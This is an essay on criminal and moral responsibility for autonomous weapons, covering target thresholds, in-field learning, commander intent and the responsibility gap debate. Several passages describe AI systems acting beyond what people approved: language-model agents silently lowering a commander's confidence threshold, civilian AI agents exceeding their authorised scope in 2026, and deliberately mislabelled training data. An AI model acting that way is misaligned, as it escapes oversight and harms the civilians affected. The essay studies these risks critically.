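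| Threshold | Armoured vehicles missed, out of 100 | Civilian vehicles matched, out of 1,000 | Chance that a match in these fields is civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 60 | 55% |
| 0.80 | 10 | 10 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 30 | 1 | 3% |

Raising the threshold spares civilians but lets tanks escape. Article 36 notes more generally that very narrow target profiles can miss real targets, while cruder ones hit other things and may need stricter limits on where the weapon operates. At a threshold of 0.95, the munition fails to attack nearly a third of the tanks, which a commander may not accept if his own troops are about to face them. Only a better model or a place with fewer civilians reduces one error without increasing the other.

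A court can infer something about an officer's intent from the threshold he chose. If he read this table and then lowered the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50, he enabled the system to match eight more of every hundred tanks and accepted that it would match civilian vehicles six times as often. More than half of his matches would then be civilian. It would still be well short of virtually certain that any single strike would hit a civilian vehicle, but he could hardly claim that he did not foresee a strike on one, such as a harvester.

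### Is it enough to intend a type of target?

A commander can want to destroy armoured vehicles and use the profile as his way of finding them. A prosecutor therefore can't prove that he intended to attack the harvester just by showing that he intended to attack whatever matched the profile and that the harvester matched. Similarly, someone who orders a taxi and gets into the first car that stops hasn't decided to get into a stranger's car. He wanted a taxi, and getting into the first car that stopped was his way of finding it.

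He loses that defence if he doesn't care what fits the profile, or if he knows what will. Suppose he lays anti-personnel mines across a path that only villagers use. He may not know who will come first, but he knows that the victim will be a civilian, and intending to hit a type of target can be enough for guilt.

A homing missile is closer to a rifle. When a pilot fires an anti-radiation missile at a radar he has already located, he intends to hit that radar, and the seeker only improves the missile's aim. If the missile turns towards a different transmitter, it has gone astray much as a shell might.

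An order to a patrol, like the munition's settings, usually specifies a type of target, as in "Destroy any armoured vehicle in these fields." Before anyone fires, the sergeant has to choose a particular vehicle, and he then forms his own intention to destroy it.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, divides the legal duty to verify targets into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that this particular object is the one about to be hit. He treats the last task as central. Before launch, an operator can decide that enemy rocket launchers are lawful targets, build a profile for them and set the threshold. But the operator can't confirm that the object a sensor will detect an hour later is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. If the weapon picks its own target, only its software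 can confirm that.

Intending to "attack whatever matches this profile" can be enough for a crime if the commander knows that the matches will be civilian. It isn't enough for a lawful attack, because someone or something must still establish that the object in the field belongs to the intended type. Mistakes are less likely when the type is narrow and distinctive. In August 2026, the ICRC again asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, which would rule out the type of target that is hardest to define by sensor readings (ICRC, 2026).

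### What changes while the weapon is in the air

No commander sets the exact time and place of the strike, so Article 36 (2019) describes a "window of uncertainty". The longer this window is, the more time there is for the facts behind the commander's decision to go out of date.

Suppose scouts count ten armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones at 2:00, and the commander launches the munition with a threshold of 0.80 and a two-hour limit. At 2:40, nine of the armoured vehicles drive away. The munition's software and settings have not changed, but the chance that its next match is civilian has risen from 18% to 69%. Norway's military manual, as Sari reports, allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. The munition met that standard at launch but no longer does.

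Human targeting has the same problem, and armies have rules for it. The British manual requires staff to keep reviewing target lists, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves out. Under the Norwegian manual, soldiers who lose sight of a person they meant to attack must identify him again. Sari concludes that the duty to verify a target continues until the attack on it begins.

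If the radio link holds and the commander hears at ten to three that the tanks have left, he can abort the attack. On Gaeta's reading of "directing" an attack, he is still directing it while he can stop it, so a court could consider what he knew at ten to three. Without a link, a court can consider only what he knew at two o'clock, including how soon his information would become unreliable. A time limit in effect sets how long he relies on that information, so if the scouts' count was reliable for half an hour, a two-hour limit was 90 minutes too long.

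Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, worry that this delay lets commanders disclaim knowledge of what a weapon did. They consider the reply, in the case of cyber weapons, that a commander who knows what his weapon can do should have known what it would do. But they note that the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges rejected a similar argument in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, holding that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. Article 28 of the Rome Statute is broader, but a weapon acting at machine speed may give the commander no warning of the harm.

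There is also a dispute about when the commander must make the legal judgement. In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari says the ICRC regards the attack as starting at activation, and that the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its period of operation, will be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can classify an object the weapon hasn't yet found. He adds that the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack where feasible, and that after activation the machine may be the one gathering it.

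Sari is right that checking has to continue after launch. He suggests that designers could return control to a person, have the software carry out the checks, or make the weapon break off when it faces a judgement beyond its ability. A munition might turn away from any tank with a civilian vehicle nearby, for example. This last option would be the easiest to build, but the munition would turn away often. For criminal guilt, though, the ICRC's focus on the moment of activation is more useful when there is no link to the weapon. Activation is then the last thing any person does, and a court needs evidence of a person's state of mind, which software checks can't supply.

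### When the targeting rule itself changes

So far the commander's information has aged while the weapon stayed the same. With in-field learning, the weapon changes too.

Imagine a reusable armed drone that fires missiles, returns to base and updates its own model after each mission. To learn from success, its software treats any vehicle that burns after a strike as a confirmed armoured vehicle and adds the image to its examples. One afternoon it hits a tank parked beside a harvester, and both burn. The harvester's image joins the "armoured" examples. After a few such incidents, harvesters that used to score 0.60 score 0.85. The threshold is still 0.80 and nobody has touched it, but the drone now attacks harvesters. (This example is invented too.)

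The drone that the commander approved in spring ignored harvesters. Any tests it passed then were of software it no longer runs. Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances, but the legal reviewers in spring assessed a different targeting rule.

Besides raising doubts about testing, Lundgren and Wood write that it would be illegal to deploy a weapon that can change its own internal states and programming, partly because it might be too unpredictable for anyone to direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects. They would consider banning such weapons in advance. They also object to writers who define autonomous weapons as weapons that learn, and then condemn all autonomous weapons because of that learning.

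That objection is fair, but their conclusion about illegality is too broad. A drone changes an internal state when it adjusts its camera to fading light or corrects for a worn propeller. Neither adjustment need affect what the drone attacks, although engineers should check that it doesn't. The legal problem arises when learning changes what the weapon will strike. Article 36 draws the same line, proposing a ban on systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force.

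### Freezing, limiting and reviewing again

Freezing the model before use is the simplest answer. Testers, reviewers and soldiers then all deal with the same targeting rule, and the commander can know what he is releasing. But a frozen model keeps misidentifying the same decoy as a target until engineers replace the model.

Another answer is to let the model change within limits that reviewers have approved beforehand. The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't govern weapons, has a rule of this kind for civilian products. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, a change needs no fresh assessment if the provider determined it at the time of the original assessment and documented it. The paper also identifies a weakness, since no standard or official guidance explicitly addresses whether a system needs a new review when monitoring shows that it has drifted.

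An army could copy the idea by letting a munition learn only when *not* to strike. The frozen model would still have to approve every target, and the learned part could only reject targets. The munition could learn to ignore wooden decoys but not to attack harvesters. This looks safe because the set of things the munition will attack can only shrink.

Even this limit can fail. Suppose the munition wrongly learns to ignore a certain type of tank. Previously it would have dived at the first such tank and destroyed itself. Now it flies on over thirty more civilian vehicles, one of which is a harvester that the frozen model has always mistaken for a tank. It attacks the harvester, so learning to reject more targets has led it to hit a civilian. Reviewers would have to test the limits over a whole mission, not only how the model classifies one image.

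*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes reviewing a weapon again after every model update, retraining or period of learning in the field. A register would record each system's identity and whether its model is fixed or versioned, and an unauthorised learning update would be grounds for revoking permission to use the system. Repeating the review is sensible for software that engineers replace every few months, but it can't work for a weapon that changes several times in one flight, because no lawyer can review each version before the next one replaces it.

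Repeated review therefore works only if the weapon stops changing long enough to be reviewed. In practice, an army would have to collect data in the field, retrain the weapon at base, then test and freeze the new version before the next launch. The army would adapt somewhat more slowly, but the commander would get a weapon whose targeting rule somebody had examined. The June 2026 draft of the UN expert group required a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the Lieber Institute piece, this means operators should delegate a verification task only if they can anticipate how the weapon will perform it and account for its performance afterwards. Few operators could do this if the weapon's targeting rule changed during flight.

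### Harpy and SPICE-250

Public descriptions of weapons in service are less dramatic than the self-changing drone. One of the two Israeli products Sari examines, the Harpy, is a loitering munition that attacks radars. Its users program it to circle over an area and search for radar signals. It compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Its users don't need to know where any radar is before they launch it, so they intend to attack a type of target rather than a particular radar.

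The SPICE-250, made by Rafael, uses a camera-like seeker. According to the Lieber Institute piece, its recognition mode learns what target types look like before a strike, then matches the seeker's images against what it has learned. Users set the policy on whether it may attack secondary targets. "Learns" could mislead here, because a weapon that learned before launch may follow a fixed rule afterwards. Its targets are also harder to describe than the Harpy's, because it relies on visible features that stand in for the legally important ones.

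Neither weapon is described as changing its own target profile after launch, which shows that class-based targeting and delay already exist without in-field learning. Two weapons are a small sample, though, and the account of the Harpy comes largely from its manufacturer, so some army may have fielded a weapon that learns in the field.

The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, detects and shoots at incoming threats by itself. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects better sensors and software to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places. Weapons that set their own goals are even more speculative. Germany once proposed reserving the term "lethal autonomous weapon" for something like them, and Article 36 called that definition futuristic.

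### What the commander wanted, and what the software counts

A weapon that recognises every target correctly can still do something its commander never wanted. Soldiers avoid this partly by knowing the commander's intent. Australian doctrine, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, makes it their duty to use initiative in pursuing that intent.

Suppose two enemy tanks are driving towards a ford, and the commander wants to keep them from crossing before dark. Six more tanks are parked in a repair yard at the edge of a village, where mechanics are running their engines. The commander has four munitions, and their targets are chosen by software instructed to destroy as many armoured vehicles as possible. A munition has a 50% chance of destroying a moving tank and a 90% chance of destroying a parked one.

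Sending all four munitions to the repair yard would destroy 3.6 tanks on average. Sending two to the yard and two to the ford would destroy 2.8, and sending all four to the ford, two for each tank, would destroy only 1.5. The software therefore attacks the yard. Both tanks cross the ford, and the explosions damage houses in the village.

A sergeant with four missiles and the same information would go to the ford. He would probably destroy fewer tanks, but he would have about a 56% chance of stopping both of the tanks that mattered, while the software's plan has no chance. He would also see little point in endangering a village to destroy tanks that couldn't fight that day.

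The software identified its targets correctly, since every one was a real tank. It followed its instruction, which left out the reason for the attack. The programmers could make each tank near the ford count as five, and the software would then send all four munitions there. But each such correction covers only a situation that someone has thought of. If those two tanks turned back, the software might keep targeting them while a third approached the ford.

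This example suggests that machines are not well suited to accepting risk, although Hepworth and colleagues, following Robert Bunker, say they are because they can quantify it. The software can perfectly calculate the odds of destroying a tank and still take a risk with the villagers that no one chose to take. An officer who accepts a risk also decides that the purpose is worth it, and he can answer for that decision.

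The commander's written statement of purpose also doesn't settle whether he is guilty. It may help him, because "stop them at the ford" shows that he wasn't trying to hit the village. But if he knew that the software counted only destroyed tanks and that the yard was beside houses, the statement may also hurt him, because it shows that he released a system he knew would not take his purpose into account.

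### Agents that interpret orders

Some developers hope to close this gap with large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, which can work from ordinary sentences. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) examines agents that use such a model to plan and operate other tools. A commander might write "we think there's a hostage on one of these trucks, figure out which one". The agent could search the available video, detect a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and report the most likely truck. With older software, programmers had to anticipate the goal before the mission.

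An agent like this breaks an order into smaller goals, reorders them as the situation changes, and keeps records of earlier missions. Davidovic gives the example of an agent that has stored a record of tree shade altering the colour of an enemy vehicle, and so proceeds with lower confidence the next time. In the terms of the table above, the agent has lowered the threshold under trees from the commander's 0.80 to 0.65, and the commander may never find out.

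She concludes that neither the commander's intent nor the developer's is enough to explain what such an agent does. Something in the agent's memory may lead it to act differently in two cases that look identical to an observer, who can't easily tell whether the agent knew more than he did or made a mistake. Human supervisors couldn't follow the agent in real time, and a second agent watching the first would also have to interpret what it saw. She therefore thinks that armies can't justify using language-model agents to combine battlefield data or manage battles when lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future.

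This argument is persuasive about an agent that changes its own standard of confidence, but less so about criminal intent. Staff officers also interpret vague orders, choose intermediate goals and remember past ambushes. If an intelligence officer wrongly reports that a harvester is a disguised tank and the commander orders a strike on it, the commander has made an honest mistake, but he still intended to strike that particular vehicle. He is in much the same position if an agent only supplies the information, except that a court can question an intelligence officer and convict him if he lied. An agent that turns "clear these fields" directly into a list of targets for munitions is a harder case, because perhaps nobody formed an intention about anything more specific than the fields.

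It is unclear how far armies have got with this. Davidovic discusses Lattice, a system by the American company Anduril that combines data from many sensors and can assign tasks to weapons, but she finds no public evidence that it runs on language-model agents. The US defence department does have plans for such agents. Its AI strategy of January 2026 called for developing them for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Days later, the department's innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Several non-military AI agents went beyond their authorised scope in 2026, but these incidents do not establish that any weapon in service runs on such an agent, or how often a weapon that did would exceed its scope.

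### Instructions for later

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Devitt suggests a more modest way to apply a person's judgement in advance. Before a mission, a commander would write an "advance control directive" setting out what an autonomous weapon may do in circumstances that are too fast or too slow for human attention. She borrows the idea from medicine, where people can write an advance care directive saying what treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

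The commander and his staff would work with the weapon in training and simulation before filling in the directive. Engineers would slow down a fast system, such as one that counters cyberattacks, so that people could examine each step. They would speed up a slow one, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, so that people wouldn't lose concentration. The directive would record who approved what, and investigators could compare it with what happened. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, presents this as a method and doesn't say what the law should require each directive to contain.

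For the munition over the farmland, a directive might require it to stop attacking if the link fails, to return if fewer than three armoured vehicles remain, and never to strike within 200 metres of a harvester. Writing this would force the commander to think about the harvest before launch. But the munition can follow the second instruction only if it can count the vehicles, and the third only if it recognises harvesters, which it does badly.

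The medical comparison also has limits. A patient's directive concerns his own body, while the farmers haven't agreed to anything. When a directive doesn't fit the situation, a doctor can ask what the patient would have wanted, but nobody aboard the munition can do the same.

A directive may be most valuable as evidence of conditional intent. A commander who writes "if the target might be a harvester, strike anyway" has decided in advance to attack harvesters in that situation. He is no less guilty if the situation arises an hour later, while he is asleep. A directive that never mentions harvesters is much weaker evidence. It might show that he was careless, or only that nobody had told him about the problem.

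### Which decisions can carry guilt?

A person who deliberately corrupts a weapon's training can have criminal intent. An engineer who labels harvesters as armoured vehicles in the training data because he wants farmers dead has decided whom the weapon will kill, although he may never learn when or where. Ordinary labelling mistakes don't show that intent. Whether the people who made them should be held responsible in some other way is a question about developers' liability.

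The officer who sets the limits is closer to the victims. He chooses the threshold, area and period for particular fields in a particular week, and he can know who works there. If he picks a profile because it matches farm machinery, his intent is as clear as that of a soldier who shoots the farmers himself. If he sets a low threshold because he wants to hit more tanks, he has accepted a risk to the people working there, and the outcome of the case will depend on how the court treats recklessness.

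Releasing the weapon turns these choices into an attack, so the person who launches it is guilty only if he has the guilty state of mind himself. If the officer who set the profile hid its real purpose from the sergeant who launched the munition, the sergeant is innocent and the officer has used him. A commander who releases a weapon that learns, or gives an order to an agent that interprets it, also decides to accept targets he hasn't foreseen. That decision alone rarely amounts to an intention to attack civilians, but it may amount to recklessness if he knew how far the weapon could depart from what he had approved and had no good reason to let it.

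A commander can also form the intent when he decides to keep using the weapon, and prosecutors may find this the easiest case to prove because by then there are records. Suppose engineers tell him on Thursday that the armed drone has learned to give harvesters a score of 0.85. On Friday he sends it out again with the threshold for attack at 0.80, knowing that the tanks have gone and that harvesters are the only tracked vehicles left in the fields. He can't blame Friday's strike on what the software learned, because he knew about it when he sent the drone out.

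## Is anyone left to blame when no soldier made the decision?

A commander who sends out an armed drone after his engineers have warned him is easy to blame. It is harder to blame anyone for a harvester the drone had already burned, when nobody knew what its software had learned. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly answer for certain killings by autonomous weapons, so using such weapons would be wrong. Much of the later writing on the responsibility gap (the alleged situation in which a machine causes a wrong and no person can fairly be blamed) responds to him.

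### The programmer, the commander and the robot

Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The robot acts for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. It hasn't malfunctioned or misread the scene. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

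In his view, the programmers aren't to blame unless they were negligent. If they told the army that the robot might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk by deploying it. A robot that learns from experience may also make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target and kill someone. Sparrow thinks this works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish him for its choices.

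That leaves the robot. An army could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot could suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would feel they had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a person, so there would be little point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers.

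Sparrow thinks someone must be responsible for killings in war because killing an enemy without anyone taking responsibility treats him like vermin. The dead man's relatives are also entitled to know who is responsible and why he died. In practice, nobody can enforce the laws of war if there is never anyone to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, and he would rule out a weapon only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to find a responsible person. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason, since nobody decides who will step on them.

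Sparrow's argument is about robots that act on something like beliefs and desires. A munition that dives at a harvester because the harvester scored 0.85 hasn't chosen anything in that sense, so the argument, even if sound, doesn't apply to it. Sparrow writes that existing systems "remain analogous to other long-range weapons". He expected the difference between these systems and the robots in his argument to shrink, because faster combat and vulnerable radio links would push armies to leave more decisions to machines. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he set out an ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting, at least in specific settings.

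### Children with rifles

Sparrow supports his argument by comparing future robots to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes his own decisions, so the adults who sent him don't fully control him. But he doesn't understand the morality of what he does well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks that children and future robots both fall between a simple tool, whose user is responsible for it, and a full moral agent, who is responsible for himself. He writes that nobody is responsible for the deaths when a child army kills civilians.

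Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, agree that some killings by children fall into such a gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. The boys' parents hadn't armed them or sent them anywhere, and if the parents couldn't reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible. But Simpson and Müller deny that this is true of child soldiers. Joseph Kony's militia, the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in central Africa, armed them and led them into attacks where unjust killings were the probable outcome. Kony and the adults who helped him are responsible for those killings.

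They add that the point doesn't depend on Kony's evil purpose. Someone who hands a learner driver the keys and lets him drive off alone is negligent, even though there is nothing wrong with driving. The person who handed over the keys can't escape blame by saying that the learner was steering.

This is a strong reply, and it uses Sparrow's own example against him, but it applies best to commanders who had reason to expect the killings. A commander who has tested his munition properly is more like a driving instructor who spent months teaching a learner, saw him pass the test and then lent him the car. If the new driver killed a pedestrian the next day, few people would blame the instructor.

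### Accepting responsibility in advance

Perhaps the commander takes on responsibility by deploying the weapon, regardless of what he could have foreseen. Sparrow requires that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible" for a death. A colonel who signs a form before the launch, promising to answer for whatever the munition does, would seem to meet the first part of this requirement.

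*Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems) takes a similar approach. It describes accountability as "the obligation to explain one's action to a forum" and argues that, for these weapons, looking for the human who performed the action isn't enough. It proposes "imputed accountability" to identify who ought to answer for actions the existing framework doesn't cover.

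The colonel's signature can justify some demands on him but not others. A woman who guarantees her brother's loan has to pay if he defaults, although she did nothing wrong. But nobody would send her to prison if he had obtained the loan by fraud. Similarly, the colonel's promise could oblige him to investigate the strike, explain it to the driver's family, and perhaps resign. It couldn't make him deserve prison for a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Sparrow's worry about unfairness to officers is therefore a good objection to punishing the colonel, but not to making him explain the strike.

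### Sharing responsibility for a tool

Sparrow assumes that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. Schieman answers that on this view no soldier has ever acted autonomously, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community and not strictly for their own. Responsibility in war is always shared. He gives the example of General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bombers that burned Japanese cities in the Second World War. People generally think LeMay far more culpable than the men who released the bombs. Schieman wonders what difference robotic bombers would have made, and it is hard to see how they would have changed LeMay's own guilt.

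Schieman also thinks that armed forces already know how to take responsibility for weapons that pick their own targets. The US Navy's Captor mine, which entered service in the late 1970s, lay under water until it detected something that sounded like a Soviet submarine, then launched a torpedo. It must have been capable of mistaking one ship for another, and it could not detect whether the United States and the Soviet Union were at war. The officers who deployed it were responsible for choosing a time and place that kept the risk to civilian ships low. Schieman would apply the same rule to smarter weapons, requiring commanders to place tighter limits on those less able to tell right from wrong.

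Schieman borrows a distinction from the scholar Heather Roff between an agent that makes its own laws and one that only has a power to act delegated by someone else. This distinction is a good answer to the idea that a weapon's "choice" relieves people of responsibility. A munition that selects a target is exercising a delegated power, and whoever delegated that power remains answerable for delegating it.

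It deals less well with the careful commander. Schieman responds to the charge that blaming him is unfair with "so much the worse for fairness", arguing that command has always been a heavy burden. This dismisses the objection too quickly, because blame that takes no account of what a commander could have known is no longer blame for anything he did. Sharing the blame doesn't help either, because if the engineers, testers, colonel and sergeant all took proper care, there is no fault to share.

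### The bridge that was built properly

Simpson and Müller accept that a "blameworthiness" gap remains, but they don't find it especially alarming. They compare weapons with bridges. Suppose an engineer designs a bridge for vehicles of up to five tons, an official inspects it, and a sign displays the limit. If a seven-ton truck brings the bridge down, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere.

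Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a product ought to have its tolerance level. With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product has met that level. If it is acceptable for one in 1,000 patients to hallucinate after taking a malaria drug, one patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug is faulty, and someone has to count the cases to find out. The company is still responsible for the harm, in the sense that it knowingly sells a drug that hurts some people, but they don't think it deserves blame for the cases that the tolerance level allows.

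On this approach, a government would decide how reliable the munition has to be, have it tested, and license it for particular conditions. The commander would be to blame if he used it over dusty fields when the licence covered only wet ones. The manufacturer would be to blame if it delivered munitions that did not meet the standard. If everyone followed the rules and the munition still killed a farmer, his death might be nobody's fault.

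The comparison with drugs has a weakness, because a patient risks hallucinating to protect herself from malaria, while the farmer gains nothing from the munition and never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller know this and argue that the moral question is whether the weapon redistributes risk fairly. But the government that sets the tolerance level is usually the one that wants to fire the munition, and it may care much more about its own soldiers than about another country's farmers. States also haven't agreed on an acceptable error rate. Until somebody sets a standard, nobody can excuse a death by saying that the munition met it, and the officials who never set one deserve some of the blame.

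### The gap in law

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, made the argument in legal terms. According to Harvard Law School, the report found that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for unlawful deaths, so future crimes would not be deterred and victims would get no retribution.

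In criminal law, the report identified gaps in both direct and command responsibility. A commander who launches a munition in good faith usually lacks the mental element for a war crime, and command responsibility requires an underlying crime, which the munition can't commit. *War Torts* adds that no person is directly guilty if no person acted wilfully, whether lawyers compare the weapon to a rifle or to a soldier who has gone rogue.

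This is mostly right as a description of the law. But JURIST's *HRW concerned over accountability for fully autonomous weapons* (2015) quotes the report as claiming that "neither criminal law nor civil law *guarantees* adequate accountability" (emphasis added). No legal system guarantees liability for every wrongful death, and prosecutors can still charge a commander who used the weapon to kill farmers.

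Sparrow describes a moral gap, which is different from a gap in the law. A legislature could close the legal gap by making commanders guilty of whatever their weapons do. If Sparrow is right, that law would be unjust and the moral gap would remain.

### Do soldiers' mistakes go unpunished too?

Heller (2023), an international lawyer in Copenhagen, thinks Human Rights Watch left out half of the comparison. Gaps in accountability count against autonomous weapons only if they are larger than the gaps that exist when states use human soldiers, of which there are many. As Bo quotes him, a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no crime. A soldier also commits no crime if his reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, provided he had no reason to suspect that it would.

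Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He expects autonomous weapons to eventually misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, and so to cause fewer deaths for which nobody is held responsible.

Heller also accuses critics of idealising human judgement when they hope that a soldier will feel compassion or refuse an order to kill civilians. He argues that compassion can't prevent an honest mistake, and that it has little chance to work when a crew drops bombs from 25,000 feet or fires a rocket at something 50 miles away. Soldiers who could refuse to murder civilians often don't. In late 2023 the Early Warning Project, which tracks mass killing, listed 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

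Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that Heller treats the soldier as "not merely flawed, but irredeemably so". In reply, Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that no army can make recruits realistically fear death in training, although fear is one of the main causes of bad decisions in combat. He doesn't claim that machines are already better. Before using an autonomous weapon, a state must show that it would follow the law at least as well as soldiers in that situation. States may be able to show this soon for weapons used at sea, but perhaps never for those used in a crowded city.

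Heller is right to ask for the comparison, but a "larger" gap can mean either that there are more wrongful strikes for which nobody is guilty or that such strikes make up a larger share of all wrongful strikes. In an invented example, soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks on vehicles and wrongly hit 20 civilian ones, 17 by honest mistake and three on purpose. Munitions carry out 1,000 similar attacks and wrongly hit eight, all after everyone had taken proper care. With munitions, the number of wrongful strikes for which nobody is guilty falls from 17 to eight, but their share of all wrongful strikes rises from 85% to 100%.

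The farmers would presumably prefer the munitions, since 12 fewer of their vehicles would burn. They would be right, because a chance to convict three soldiers can't be worth 12 more burned vehicles. Someone who thinks every victim is owed a guilty person might still care about the proportion of victims who get one. If the munitions wrongly hit 19 vehicles instead of eight, the choice would be much closer, and losing the ability to punish anyone might then be a good reason to send soldiers.

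Nobody has real numbers on how often soldiers misidentify things. The figures for Afghanistan and Iraq show only what share of the casualties came from misidentification. Soldiers could identify 9,999 out of 10,000 vehicles correctly, and misidentification could still account for most of the civilians they killed.

The comparison with honest mistakes also doesn't resolve Sparrow's original case, in which a robot understands that soldiers are surrendering and bombs them anyway. A human pilot who did that could go to prison. If anyone ever builds a robot capable of this, it will create a gap in responsibility unlike any left by soldiers' honest mistakes.

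### Whose mistake was it?

Bo agrees that soldiers' mistakes usually go unpunished, but she doesn't accept that this is inevitable. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless. The planner thinks the commander pushed him into an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander thinks he acted on good information. Calling such a strike a "mistake" can hide faults in how the organisation works. If this is common, it is a very low standard for autonomous weapons to leave no more deaths unanswered for than soldiers do.

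She also doubts that anyone can compare human mistakes with machine mistakes, because there are few statistics on how often people get targets wrong, and people and machines increasingly make mistakes together. She cites press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. One source said that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. If the man was a civilian, the error belongs partly to whoever decided what should count as suspicious, partly to the software and partly to the person who approved the target after 20 seconds. Some human errors are "forced", meaning that earlier faults in the system made them inevitable.

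Heller answers that psychologists have found ways to study decisions under stress, and that armies have extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot. He accepts that teams of people and machines need study, though he expects some states, especially poorer ones, to use autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers. He says it is an empirical question whether software improves or distorts its users' decisions.

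Bo is right that we learn little about a team from the accuracy of its software alone, and that it may be impossible to divide a team's mistakes into human ones and machine ones. An army could still run the same exercise with an ordinary patrol and with a patrol that uses targeting software, and count how many civilian vehicles each one hits, without deciding who caused which error. Heller's argument could rest on that comparison. If the second patrol hits far fewer civilians, the fact that some of its mistakes go unpunished is a weak reason not to use the software. Heller hasn't shown that it would hit fewer, nor has Bo shown that it would leave a larger responsibility gap.

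An exercise like that wouldn't help an investigator decide whom to blame for a single farmer's death. She needs an analysis like Bo's, which traces the decisions back through everyone who shaped the strike, including people who never went near the war.

### The people who built it

Most of a weapon's developers finish their work long before anyone launches it, often in peacetime. The Elements of Crimes requires that a war crime involve conduct that "took place in the context of and was associated with" an armed conflict. An engineer who deliberately labels harvesters as armoured vehicles might therefore argue that he committed no war crime because he did so two years before the war began.

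A prosecutor's best argument is that the engineer committed the crime through the officer who launched the munition, and that the attack took place during the war. Article 25 of the Rome Statute allows this charge even if the officer is innocent. Charging the engineer as an accomplice might be harder. International judges have accepted that an accomplice can help before the crime takes place, but someone else must commit that crime, and an officer who launched the munition in good faith hasn't committed one. No court has tested these arguments, and when Bo wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems.

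The timing problem shrinks if developers keep updating the software during the war. An engineer who releases a new model on Monday for strikes on Tuesday would struggle to argue that his work was unconnected to the conflict.

Causation is also difficult to establish because other people test the weapon, approve it, choose its settings and launch it between the engineer's work and the strike. Bo explains that courts ask whether a later event broke the chain and whether the harm was foreseeable, and that an opaque model may make these questions impossible to answer. Even with a transparent model, two people's faults may each be enough to cause the strike. Suppose that careless labelling raised a harvester's score from 0.85 to 0.97, and that a careless officer set the threshold at 0.80 when he should have set it at 0.95. Correcting only one of these faults would not have prevented the strike,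 because the score would still have been above the threshold.

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Careless labels (score 0.97) | Strike | Strike |
| Careful labels (score 0.85) | Strike | No strike |

The engineer and the officer can each truthfully say that the munition would have struck the harvester even if he had done his own job properly. If a court asked only whether the strike would have happened without each man's mistake, it would have to clear them both, though the farmer would be alive if both had been careful. Courts can avoid this by asking whether a person contributed substantially to the result. That test covers both men, but it may also cover many others, since dozens of people may have contributed to one model.

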